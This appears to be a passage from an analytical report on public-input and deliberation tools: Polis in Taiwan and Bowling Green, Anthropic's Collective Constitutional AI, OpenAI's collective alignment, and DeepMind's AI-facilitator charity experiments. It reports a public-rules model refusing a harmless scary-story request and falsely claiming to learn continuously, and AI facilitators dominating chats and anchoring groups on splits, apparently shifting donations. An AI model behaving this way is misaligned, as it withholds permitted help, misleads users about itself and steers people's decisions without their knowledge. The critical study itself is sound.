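The software found four groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second, and two from the third day onward. Small and colleagues describe the final two as supporters and opponents of Uber. The map's first axis captured 22% of the variation in votes and its second 6.2%, so the map leaves out more than 70%. Moats and Tseng found that many "anti-Uber" participants liked Uber's low prices and flexible work, while many "pro-Uber" participants wanted it to carry insurance and obey local rules. But they drew their own network from positive votes alone, and acknowledge that this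 may hide some of the division.

Several statements had support in both groups. According to *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, 95% of participants across the groups agreed that the government should use the occasion to make taxi companies improve, so that their drivers and passengers got the same quality of service as Uber's. Both sides also wanted drivers to carry liability insurance.

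On 27 August the stakeholders discussed the results in front of a live online audience (transcript, archive.tw, 2015). Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped run vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, presented six joint recommendations and said that some of them contradicted each other. They included fair regulation that did not protect vested interests, and a way of taxing Uber that would convince the public. The transport ministry and Uber could both endorse "fair regulation" because neither had to define it. A ministry official argued that other countries were now adopting the kind of rules Taiwan already had for taxis. Uber's representatives were encouraged that, by their account, 80 to 90% of participants wanted new regulations.

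In a later interview on archive.tw, Tang recalled that Uber agreed at the meeting to give the government its insurance terms. A taxi company offered to launch a new class of taxi if the ministry allowed higher prices at busy times, and the minister accepted.

The conflict still continued for years. Fortune (2016) reported in November that the transport authorities would ask Apple and Google to remove Uber's apps from their Taiwanese stores. In 2019 the ministry pressed Uber to become a taxi company, and an Uber executive told the Taipei Times (2019) that a responsible government would appoint someone to lead a consultation. When the new rule passed that May, Uber complained that it ignored 7,000 public comments.

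Tang says that under the eventual settlement, Uber operates as a registered taxi fleet and does not undercut the meter. Taxis no longer have to be yellow and can charge more when demand is high, and rural cooperatives can use the same law to run their own app-based services. Moats and Tseng credit the consultation with leading the ministry to revise several clauses. The settlement fits the shared wish for better taxis and a regulated Uber. But the ministry itself had to decide whether Uber belonged under taxi law, the question that had divided the groups. It is impossible to know what the ministry would have done without Polis.

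### What reaches the consensus list

In the Uber conversation, small changes in wording determined whether a topic divided people. Small and colleagues report that opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that taxi services could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer, but both considered safety a top priority.

Group-aware consensus ranks the softer version of a statement higher. If 95% of both groups agree that safety should come first, the statement scores 0.90. If 95% of one group and 20% of the other agree that Uber drivers should take the taxi drivers' exam, that statement scores 0.19. A minister would learn much more from the second result, but only the first statement would appear at the top of the list.

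Some shared statements are still specific demands. Compulsory insurance, for example, costs somebody money, and officials might not have guessed that Uber's supporters wanted it too. But the score doesn't increase when a statement is specific or important. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that an ideal measure would identify high approval on the issues that matter most to the discussion. Small and colleagues had already proposed letting participants mark a statement as important to them.

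In an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, over 2,000 people voted on more than 600 statements. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* notes that the statements covered divisive issues such as immigration and LGBTQ rights, but that people overwhelmingly wanted to talk about things they agreed on, such as traffic. That is encouraging, although twenty popular statements about traffic may matter less to a town than one bitter argument about who is welcome there. A conversation about AI succession could have the same problem. Supporters and opponents would probably agree that no transition should be cruel, and anyone who read only the consensus list might think the two sides were close to agreement on succession itself.

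Other selection rules would give a different picture of a group's opinions. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, treat the task as electing a committee, with statements as the candidates. They want a slate, or short list of statements, that represents a population's range of views, including conflicting ones. The slate should also be proportional, so if nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite, the majority's view should fill nine tenths of the space. In their tests on drug reviews and a Polis deliberation, a system that used GPT-4o to build such slates did better than four alternatives on satisfaction and proportionality. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis.

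### Seeds, moderation and order

Small and colleagues want Polis to shift power over the agenda from organisers to participants, but organisers still have a lot of it. Organisers can "seed" a conversation by posting statements before it opens. In Gelauff's collection, they wrote a median of 23 seed statements, which made up about 18% of the statements in the typical conversation by the end.

In the Uber case, the moderator posted early statements that Uber drivers should have insurance and that the company should pay tax where it operates. Both issues were among the shared concerns that emerged weeks later. People may well have raised them anyway, but the organisers made sure they were on the list.

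Seeds can also bring disagreement into a conversation. In Gelauff's data, a majority of voters agreed with 70% of the opening seeds but with 84% of the statements participants wrote. An organiser who wants to know where people differ may have to write some divisive statements.

Moderators can reject statements before or after others have seen them. In the Uber conversation, moderators kept only 98 of almost 200 statements. Moats and Tseng report that the moderator deleted several long comments that accused the government of failing to enforce its own laws. A shorter version, probably written by the moderator, said that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens did not need to give their opinions. It ended with more negative votes than any other statement. It also combined two claims, so a person who wanted Uber suspended but was glad to be consulted had no good way to vote.

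Moderators rejected about 45% of the participants' statements in Gelauff's collection, although the share in a typical conversation was much lower. Gelauff found that rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes drew more passes than comparable statements but not significantly more disagreement, which suggests that moderators mostly removed confusing or irrelevant material. The test can't detect bias against statements that moderators rejected before anyone had voted.

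The software also chooses the order in which people see statements. It draws the next one at random, with a probability proportional to this priority:

priority = [A × (1 − S) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

A is the estimated share of all voters who agree, S is the share who pass, and E measures how well the statement separates people on the map. The last factor favours new statements because it starts at 9 when the number of votes, N, is zero and falls towards 1 as votes come in.

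Gelauff calculates that the formula gives a statement with ten agree votes 121 times the priority of one with ten disagree votes, if both separate people equally well. Showing a statement to more people does not by itself raise the proportion who agree with it. But if the first ten voters happen to dislike a statement, the minority who would have supported it may never see it. In conversations with many statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available, so the order greatly affects which statements people vote on.

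The Uber conversation took place before Polis introduced this formula in 2018. A bug later gave every statement equal priority from March 2025 until July 2026, and Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment. If the weighting explains why popular statements dominate, conversations held during those months should look more divided.

### Bowling Green and Sensemaker

In 2025 Bowling Green used Polis again, this time with a language model to summarise the results. Officials in surrounding Warren County wanted ideas for a 25-year plan and worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, on a consultation called What Could BG Be?, which ran from 14 February to 17 March. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting might draw 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports that nearly 8,000 residents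 contributed 3,940 ideas to the consultation and cast over a million votes.

Moderators had a large role here too. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050*, a week before the end, that residents had submitted about 5,500 statements and that nearly 3,500 remained after moderation, which mainly removed repetition. The ideas ranged from a new supermarket to a local Fairness Ordinance.

After voting closed, Jigsaw's Sensemaker tool, which runs on Google's Gemini model, sorted the ideas by theme, measured how much agreement each had attracted, and wrote a public report. Apolitical says this took minutes instead of the days or weeks people would have needed. Polis's developers had already explored such uses in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), where they found that limits on how much text a model could read at once significantly affected the quality of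 the results. Models can now read much more.

The language model could not affect the votes, because people had already cast them, but it did affect how readers learned about them. In the public report, What Could BG Be?, the summary for "Equity & Inclusion" says that the conversation centred on creating a welcoming and inclusive community. From that sentence alone, a reader can't tell whether residents agreed about how to do it, or whether some opposed the idea. (How often AI summaries drop people's views is a separate question, which other researchers have measured.)

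Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* claims that the tool saved an average of 28 days of work and that 83% of surveyed residents believed the report would lead to a better plan. Both figures come from the company that sells the model, and neither measures accuracy. An independent evaluation could have human analysts write a report from the same votes, then ask residents to compare the two reports without knowing who wrote each. WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, 'We the People' project* reports that the organisers have moved on to a national project, "We the People". Anthropic has used Polis to collect rules for a chatbot.

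### Disagreement in the open

The best defence of Polis is that it produces more than a consensus list. Its map shows that groups exist, and its detailed report lists the statements that set each one apart. To find these statements, the software divides the share of a group's members who agree with a statement by the share of everyone else who agrees, and checks that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If 80% of a group agree and only 20% of the others do, the ratio is 4. Readers can therefore look up where people disagree, which a single group statement might leave out.

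Organisers can show participants the full map, a simpler display with a few divisive and shared statements, or nothing. Small and colleagues say that the full map puts some audiences off, and that no study had yet measured how the displays affect people's behaviour. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people as two distinct groups may harden the division. In the Uber case, the software settled on two groups slightly before the comments became an argument for and against the company, though it may have detected a split that was already forming.

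Anyone can also inspect Polis's code. The developers released it in 2016 at the request of the Taiwanese government, according to Participedia. Gelauff could work out the 121-to-1 advantage and describe the bug because the formulas are public. Doing the same for a private company's system would be much harder.

Although Polis's code is public, a particular result is still hard to check because the exported files don't record when moderators accepted or rejected a statement, which statements each person saw, or the intermediate groupings that led to the final one. Gelauff tried to reproduce the reported groups from these files and failed. He recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting closes, and that developers start recording what participants saw and when.

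## Collective Constitutional AI: a public writes rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans, using Polis, what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic then trained a language model on their answers. The Collective Intelligence Project wanted to learn how public input can shape AI development (*CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*). Huang, Liao and colleagues believe this was the first language model fine-tuned (trained further) on principles collected from the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

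People did most of the mediating. They seeded and moderated the conversation, then merged and reworded the statements it produced. A language model was used only at the end, to judge how well a chatbot's responses fitted the rules. Huang and colleagues are frank about the choices they made, so readers can work out what effect many of those choices had on the result.

### How written rules train a model

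Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method for training a language model on a written set of principles, called a constitution. A typical principle is "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." For each prompt in a large collection, a language model grades two possible responses by picking the one that fits a principle better. A preference model learns from these picks to score responses, and the chatbot then learns to give responses that score well.

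At the time of the experiment, Claude's constitution had 58 principles, written by Anthropic employees who borrowed from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the experiment, acknowledges that having employees write the constitution gives developers an "outsized role" in selecting a model's values.

### Who took part

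The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers could not match the sample on race because PureSpectrum's tracking tools did not cover race.

The organisers also screened people by asking what they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and what they had read news about in the past four months. Only people who picked generative AI both times could take part. The organisers added the screen because participants in their pilots had been confused and submitted off-topic statements, including a ramble about going on vacation.

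Huang and colleagues assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen required people to have both read and talked about generative AI, which is a much higher bar. The sample probably represents Americans who were already following the subject. People who weren't following it had no vote, though chatbots may affect them just as much.

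Participants voted as in any Polis conversation, except that they had to cast 30 votes before they could add a rule of their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues show 708 people in one group and 386 in the other, a total of 1,094, which is 92 more than took part. Anthropic explains in a note to its own version of the figure that it shows the raw data, before the organisers removed invalid participants, and that the final numbers differ slightly. The reported average of 34 votes per person seems to come from the raw data too. At that average, it would take about 1,125 people to cast the 38,252 votes, whereas 1,002 people would have cast about 38 each. The group sizes are therefore approximate, but this doesn't change the findings much.

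### Seeds and deletions

The organisers opened the conversation with 21 seed statements. Seven came from Anthropic's constitution, and the organisers wrote the rest to cover a range of views. They used seeds because people in pilots without them didn't understand what kind of statement to write.

Nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final public constitution, some merged with participants' statements. Five of the nine came from Anthropic's constitution. The organisers had tagged eight seeds as potentially controversial, such as "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". None of the eight was included, although participants supplied a rule similar to one of them, on conspiracy theories.

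Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. The results partly support this view, since the seeds account for about one in eight of the final rules and got through at roughly the same rate as other statements. But seeds can also influence what other people write. The first participants had fewer than 30 statements to vote on, so they had to vote on all of them, including every seed, before they could add their own. If somebody later proposed the same rule in different words, the moderators could delete it as a duplicate and keep the seed's wording. The organisers could have measured the seeds' influence by giving different seeds to two random halves of the sample.

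Some of the disagreement also came from the seeds. Huang and colleagues quote two examples of conflicting public statements that failed to win support across the groups. One puts the common good above individual rights, and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare. The public did disagree about these statements, but both are word-for-word copies of seeds that the organisers wrote.

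The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the conversation alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and rewrote others where it could, such as changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." It kept 275 of the 1,127 statements. About three quarters were therefore removed, compared with about 45% of participants' statements across the Polis conversations that Gelauff collected.

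The organisers removed some statements as irrelevant, including "The AI should report illegal activity". They reasoned that the model could not report anything to anyone, and that changing its constitution would not give it the ability. This was true of a chatbot that only wrote text, though a model with access to email could now follow such a rule. The statement also contained a value judgment. People might disagree sharply about whether a chatbot should inform on its users, and the vote could have shown how much they disagreed.

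### A cut-off borrowed from the company

The organisers ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus, Polis's measure of support across opinion groups. The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The organisers then had to decide where to cut off the list.

Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took public statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas from those as well. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They say they matched the number because they wanted the two constitutions to be comparable and because they had not modified the training algorithms, which they knew worked with a constitution of that size. They add that there was no "true" reference point for the cut-off.

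Here are two invented rules that fall on either side of the line. Each score is the product of the support in the two groups, and overall support reflects the approximate group sizes:

| Rule | Support in larger group | Support in smaller group | Overall support | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 75% | 88% | 0.71 | Excluded |
| Second | 86% | 85% | 86% | 0.73 | Included |

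The first rule has more supporters but fails because the smaller group likes it less. Someone who wants to protect minorities may approve of that. The exact cut-off is harder to defend because it depends on the length of a company document, which is unrelated to how much Americans agree. If Anthropic's employees had written down 120 ideas, the cut-off would have been lower and more of the public's rules would have qualified.

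The third decimal place also suggests more precision than the votes can support. The 275 statements averaged at most about 140 votes each, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. If 85% of each group truly supported a rule, chance differences in who voted on it would typically move its score by about 0.05 in either direction. Since the median score was 0.70, chance probably determined whether quite a few statements near the cutoff passed.

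Huang and colleagues mention that they could have avoided a cut-off by keeping every statement and giving the more popular ones more weight in training.

### Merging and rewording

Three people independently looked for statements with much the same meaning, then settled their differences by consensus. They reduced ten statements about objectivity and bias to four, and three about racism, sexism and discrimination to one. Polis shows each person only some of the statements, so people may repeat an idea without knowing that somebody has already proposed it. The organisers worried that, without merging, repeated ideas would get extra weight by accident. They also didn't know how a long and repetitive constitution would affect training.

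But repetition can be a sign that people care about something. Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and says it is not sure it made the right choice. The company's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless", so only the public's list lost its emphasis before the two were compared.

Merging could also change what a rule meant. One participant wrote "The AI should not wish to eradicate humans", which is about what an AI wants. The organisers combined it with a seed statement from Anthropic's constitution, that an AI shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity. The merged rule is to prefer the response that is "less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity". It leaves out the part about wishes, although some people surely fear an AI that wants to eradicate humanity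 and is waiting for a chance.

Finally, the organisers turned each statement into an instruction for the grader. Participants had voted on sentences such as "The AI should be respectful", because the organisers found this form clearer to the public. Constitutional AI normally uses sentences that begin "Choose the response that...". Two statements that AI should never control or rule humans became part of "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." This changed a ban into a comparison, so the grader has to choose a response even if both break the rule. That would have been hard to avoid entirely, since the method works by comparing responses. The organisers considered inserting each statement unchanged into a standard template, which would have involved less editing, but they preferred a style they knew to work.

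Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) has 75 rules. Some are specific, such as choosing the response least likely to be useful for scams. Others are extremely vague, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" or the most "worthwhile" one. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, object that applying a principle like the "good qualities" one is itself a value judgment, which shifts the power to set norms away from the public. They have a point. Nearly everyone can vote for good qualities, but the grader, a language model that the company built, then decides which qualities are good.

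The rules can also conflict. One favours a response that goes along with the conversation "without filter", and another favours good manners in every scenario. The organisers included each rule independently and left the trade-offs to the model, although Huang and colleagues say such choices will need much more human input.

### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues found that about 50% of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The organisers' seeds contributed to the apparent agreement between the company and the public. If half of the 75 public rules overlap (about 37), five of those began as seeds taken from Anthropic's constitution.

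The lists differ noticeably on threats to humanity and an AI's own desires, power or identity, the subjects closest to succession. Most of the last 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles concern these subjects, while the public list has only a handful of comparable rules. We can't tell from the votes whether participants cared less about these matters or didn't think of them while filling in a survey about a chatbot.

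The vote showed little polarisation. Huang and colleagues scored each statement as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, the score a statement gets if 85% agree, 10% disagree and 5% pass. They suggest that public participation in AI development could therefore transcend partisan divides. I think this is too hopeful, because it is easy to agree that a chatbot should be honest, kind and helpful. People who endorse the same principle may still want different behaviour, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

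To test the rules in practice, the organisers trained two fairly small models that differed only in their constitution. The public model used the public's 75 rules, and the standard model used Anthropic's 58.

The public model scored 72.3% on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model. Human raters found them about equally helpful. On a separate rating of harm, the models were 22 Elo points apart, which would mean that raters preferred one to the other about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, but they refer to the score as harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another, so it isn't clear which model did better. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

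The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether the models fell back on stereotypes when a question couldn't be answered from the information given. The public model was less biased than the standard model on all nine social dimensions tested, and the gap was relatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's rule about accessibility may explain this. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small. The comparison used a single pair of models, and repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

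The public's input did not remove the models' political lean. Anthropic reported that both models' survey answers were slightly closer to those of self-described liberals than to those of conservatives. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to every political group's than the standard model's were. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to the public model declining to give an opinion more often.

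None of these tests measures whether the public model follows the public's rules, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of this. Instead, two of them read both constitutions and wrote prompts to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained that it was real, while the standard model said it had no view. The public model's answer seems better here, and it fits the public's emphasis on facts.

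Other examples reflect less well on the public model. The public constitution has a rule to choose the response that is "least scary", and the public model refused a request for a scary story about death. Most people who supported that rule were probably thinking of a chatbot that frightens its users, not of ghost stories. Another rule favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously, while the standard model explained that it did not change in response to new information. The rule seems to have encouraged an exaggerated claim, despite the other rules about honesty.

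These examples were picked to show contrasts, so they don't show how often either model behaves this way. But they do suggest a gap in the vote, since participants chose among abstract rules without seeing how a chatbot would apply them. Huang and colleagues say they could have shown participants examples of model behaviour, and that letting people deliberate together might also have produced a more considered result.

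The training data may also have weakened the effect of the public's rules. The organisers used the same prompts for both models, and some of the public's rules had little bearing on those prompts. A model can't learn much from a rule about disability if hardly any prompt involves disability. Anthropic says using the same prompts was likely a mistake, which the team noticed too late to correct.

### The company on both sides

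The public was supposed to set rules for Anthropic's kind of product, and Anthropic took part in nearly every step of the experiment. Two of its employees and two people from the Collective Intelligence Project merged and reworded the public's statements. A third of the seed statements came from Anthropic's constitution, which also determined the length of the final list. Anthropic employees trained and tested the models, and the company remained free to decide whether to use any of the rules in its commercial chatbot.

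There is no sign that Anthropic used this position to get the answers it wanted. Its partner did the moderating, and the organisers published their data, code and reasons, so outsiders can trace a seed into the final list. Some involvement was also hard to avoid, since the team doubted it could have trained the models without working closely with the method's inventors. But a developer only has to be involved in the training. An independent body could have chosen the seeds, set the cut-off and edited the rules, then given Anthropic a finished constitution. Other researchers could still repeat the editing from the published votes and see how much their 75 rules differ from the original ones.

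OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tried a different approach in 2025. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, judged actual responses instead of abstract rules. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. This should help with the scary-story problem, because people could see the behaviour they were choosing.

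OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the responses. It then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training, and the 80% figure does not show that the public would agree with 80% of the text.

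OpenAI used both a researcher and an automated system to turn disagreements into proposed changes. The automated system looked for changes that would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't take the final proposals back to the participants, so it can't be sure it understood them correctly.

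OpenAI had reasons for keeping the decision to itself. Participants judged each prompt on its own and didn't have to consider, for instance, whether a permissive rule would help someone run political persuasion on a massive scale. But OpenAI also says that the higher a rule stands in the Model Spec's order of authority, the less likely public input is to change it, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that a broad group of its own staff approves the final updates. It also introduces test scenarios that check whether models comply with the Model Spec, which begins to fill the gap that Huang and colleagues left, although here too the company is testing itself.

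Konya and colleagues propose a different division of work, in which the public decides what a chatbot should achieve and experts work out how. They tried this on questions about mental health with about 600 Americans and seven mental health experts. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted objectives from what the first half of the participants said, the experts revised them, and the second half voted. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every population segment the researchers checked, such as each age group and political party. (If opinion groups counted as segments, both rules in the table above would pass this test.) The resulting sets of objectives had 96 to 98% support.

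The experts then wrote the rules and rated how well each one served the objectives, with an average rating of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. The public never voted on the rules, so near-unanimous support for the objectives does not amount to near-unanimous support for the rules. Still, leaving the rules to experts makes sense for a subject like mental health, where people may agree that a chatbot should keep a user in crisis alive but not know which response is most likely to do it. It would help less with questions on which people disagree about the goal.

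Anthropic replaced its constitution in January 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was moving from a simple list of principles, the format that the public had helped to fill in 2023, towards explaining to the model why it should behave in certain ways. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, including two Catholic clergymen. Anthropic says that publishing the text allows people to give useful feedback, but Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution* as a statement of Anthropic's intentions for Claude, and the lead authors work for the company.

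The list of authors also includes "several Claude models", and Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to produce many kinds of training data. AI systems now help to write the rules that govern them, whereas in 2023 a language model only graded responses against rules that people had written and edited.

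## Live AI facilitators: the charity allocation experiments

An AI facilitator joins a group's live chat, where it sums up what people have written, asks questions and prompts quiet members. By contrast, the Habermas Machine keeps the members of a group apart, and Polis doesn't let participants reply to each other. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind had groups divide real money among charities with and without a facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but people preferred having them, and at least one charity seems to have received less money because of them.

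### Nine charities and $7,200

The two studies had 879 participants, who chatted by text in groups of three under animal pseudonyms. Each group completed three rounds, each covering three of the nine charities. In each round, members privately divided a budget, talked for five minutes, then privately divided it again. The average of their final divisions became the group's allocation.

The researchers told participants that groups which agreed more would have more influence over the real $7,200. This gave people a reason to take the task seriously, but also to settle for whatever the others would accept. Someone who cared about rainforests might do more for them by agreeing to a split that gave them 30% than by holding out for 50%.

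Study 1, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instruction to help the group explore its options and move towards an exact split. Study 2, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation styles with no facilitator. The summarising facilitator was told to recap people's views and never suggest an allocation. The principles-based facilitator watched for six common problems, such as one member staying quiet or the group agreeing before anyone had given a reason, and was supposed to step in only when it detected one. Every group tried all three conditions in its study, in random order.

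The main outcome was the change in a consensus score between the two private allocations. The score rescales Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares how far members differ on the same charity with how far all the group's figures differ from each other. A group scores 100 if its three members split the money identically, and 25 if their figures for the same charity are no closer together than figures drawn at random from all their answers.

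This means that the same gap between members lowers the score less when their splits are lopsided than when they are even. If each member gives 40% to a different charity and 30% to each of the other two, they differ by at most ten points on any charity but score 0. If they propose 80/10/10, 70/20/10 and 70/10/20, they also differ by at most ten points but score about 97. Parisi and colleagues found small differences between conditions on simpler measures too, such as how far members' allocations moved towards each other, so this quirk doesn't explain their main result.

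### Agreement, inclusion and trust

These are the averages for Study 2:

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Satisfied with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard and understood (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
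| Inequality between members (variance in messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Talking brought people much closer together, with or without a facilitator. The score rose by 29 points with no facilitator, 32 with the summarising one and 26 with the principles-based one, and neither facilitator's result differed significantly from the result without one. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive, which is hard to reconcile with the score rising less with the principles-based facilitator than with none.

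At least half of the groups without a facilitator finished with a perfect score, so a facilitator had little disagreement left to remove. The Habermas Machine's groups, which disagreed less after written mediation, were discussing political questions on which people are slower to compromise.

Participants still favoured the facilitated rounds when they compared all three (p < 0.001). Those who had said they cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer having no facilitator (r = −0.32). In Study 1, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude, although those two models dominated the conversation. Gemini wrote about 540 words per round, while the three group members together wrote 116.

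The researchers coded 196 of people's comments on why they preferred a facilitator as being about inclusivity. One participant wrote that it "made sure everyone was heard". But group members did not share the conversation more evenly with a facilitator, and they sent slightly fewer messages. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion.

The evidence for an illusion is mixed. In ratings given immediately after each round, people felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one. They described feeling included only in their later explanations. Message counts are also a crude measure of inclusion, because a quiet member may send one message either way but have more influence if the facilitator gets the others to respond to it.

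Parisi and colleagues also claim that participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators steered the result. But they surveyed participants about satisfaction, feeling heard and comfort with the facilitator, not about trust, and satisfaction was the same in all three conditions. A more accurate claim would be that people preferred the kinds of round in which the money shifted. This comparison doesn't show that the groups whose allocations shifted most liked their facilitator most. It does show that people can be happy with a mediator that changes their decision, so a good satisfaction rating is not evidence that the mediator did not influence the result.

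### Where the money moved

Parisi and colleagues found the shift when they compared the charities one by one. The share of a round's budget that groups gave to the Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organisations, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one (p < 0.001). The average charity gets a third of a round's budget, so the larger drop is about a sixth of a typical share.

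Groups with Gemini in Study 1 gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than groups with no facilitator did. This comparison is much weaker because Study 1 had no rounds without a facilitator, so the baseline apparently comes from Study 2, which had different participants.

The sums were small. If every round had counted equally, the two shifts would have cost the Global Fund for Women roughly $65 of the $6,281 donated in Study 2. It still received $838 across both studies, just over a ninth of the total.

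The analysis was exploratory rather than planned. The researchers had set out to study consensus, preferences and the pattern of conversation, and they chose the number of groups to detect changes in consensus. Nine charities and two styles allow 18 comparisons, so about one would be expected to fall below the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. Parisi and colleagues report neither a correction for this nor confidence intervals. But a p-value below 0.001 would stay under 0.05 even after the simplest correction, which multiplies it by 18. It also implies that the 95% interval for the larger shift is no wider than about 2 to 9 points.

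That calculation depends on whether the test counted each group member as a separate observation. The experiment used Welch's t-test, which assumes independent observations, but three people who have just agreed on a split are close to a single observation. If the test counted them as three, the uncertainty could be up to 1.7 times as large as the test estimated, which would raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.06. Averaging each group's answers before running the test would avoid the problem.

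The agreement between the two styles is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both are compared with the same rounds without a facilitator, about 75 of which included the Global Fund for Women. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to it, both facilitators would appear to have lowered its share. The shift is plausible but not yet established, so researchers should predict the drop in advance and run a new experiment to see whether it happens again.

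Nobody had told the facilitators to favour any charity, though other researchers have tested deliberately biased assistants. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that facilitators can turn a passing proposal into an anchor by repeating it. In one Study 1 conversation about two animal charities and one for orphans, one member had given the orphans 20%, and another had given them nothing but was willing to change. Gemini restated both positions. The first member then offered to give each animal charity 50%. Gemini put that split to the group, asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans, and collected each member's agreement. Less than three minutes into the conversation, the group had settled on giving the orphans nothing. It might well have reached that split anyway, since all three members preferred animals.

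In another conversation, GPT-5 mini offered three example splits of its own. One member picked one, and GPT-5 mini averaged it with another member's proposal to produce a compromise. The negotiation now included numbers that no person had suggested. The group ran out of time before agreeing.

Repetition could explain why allocations moved more for charities on which people's views varied widely. It doesn't explain why the Global Fund for Women lost, because repeating a generous proposal should have helped it. Researchers could test the idea by forbidding some facilitators from mentioning numbers.

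### Tasks with a right answer

Even if the facilitators did lower the Global Fund for Women's share, nobody can say whether that was a mistake, because there is no correct way to divide money between women's rights and clean oceans. To find out whether facilitators improve decisions, researchers need a task with a best answer.

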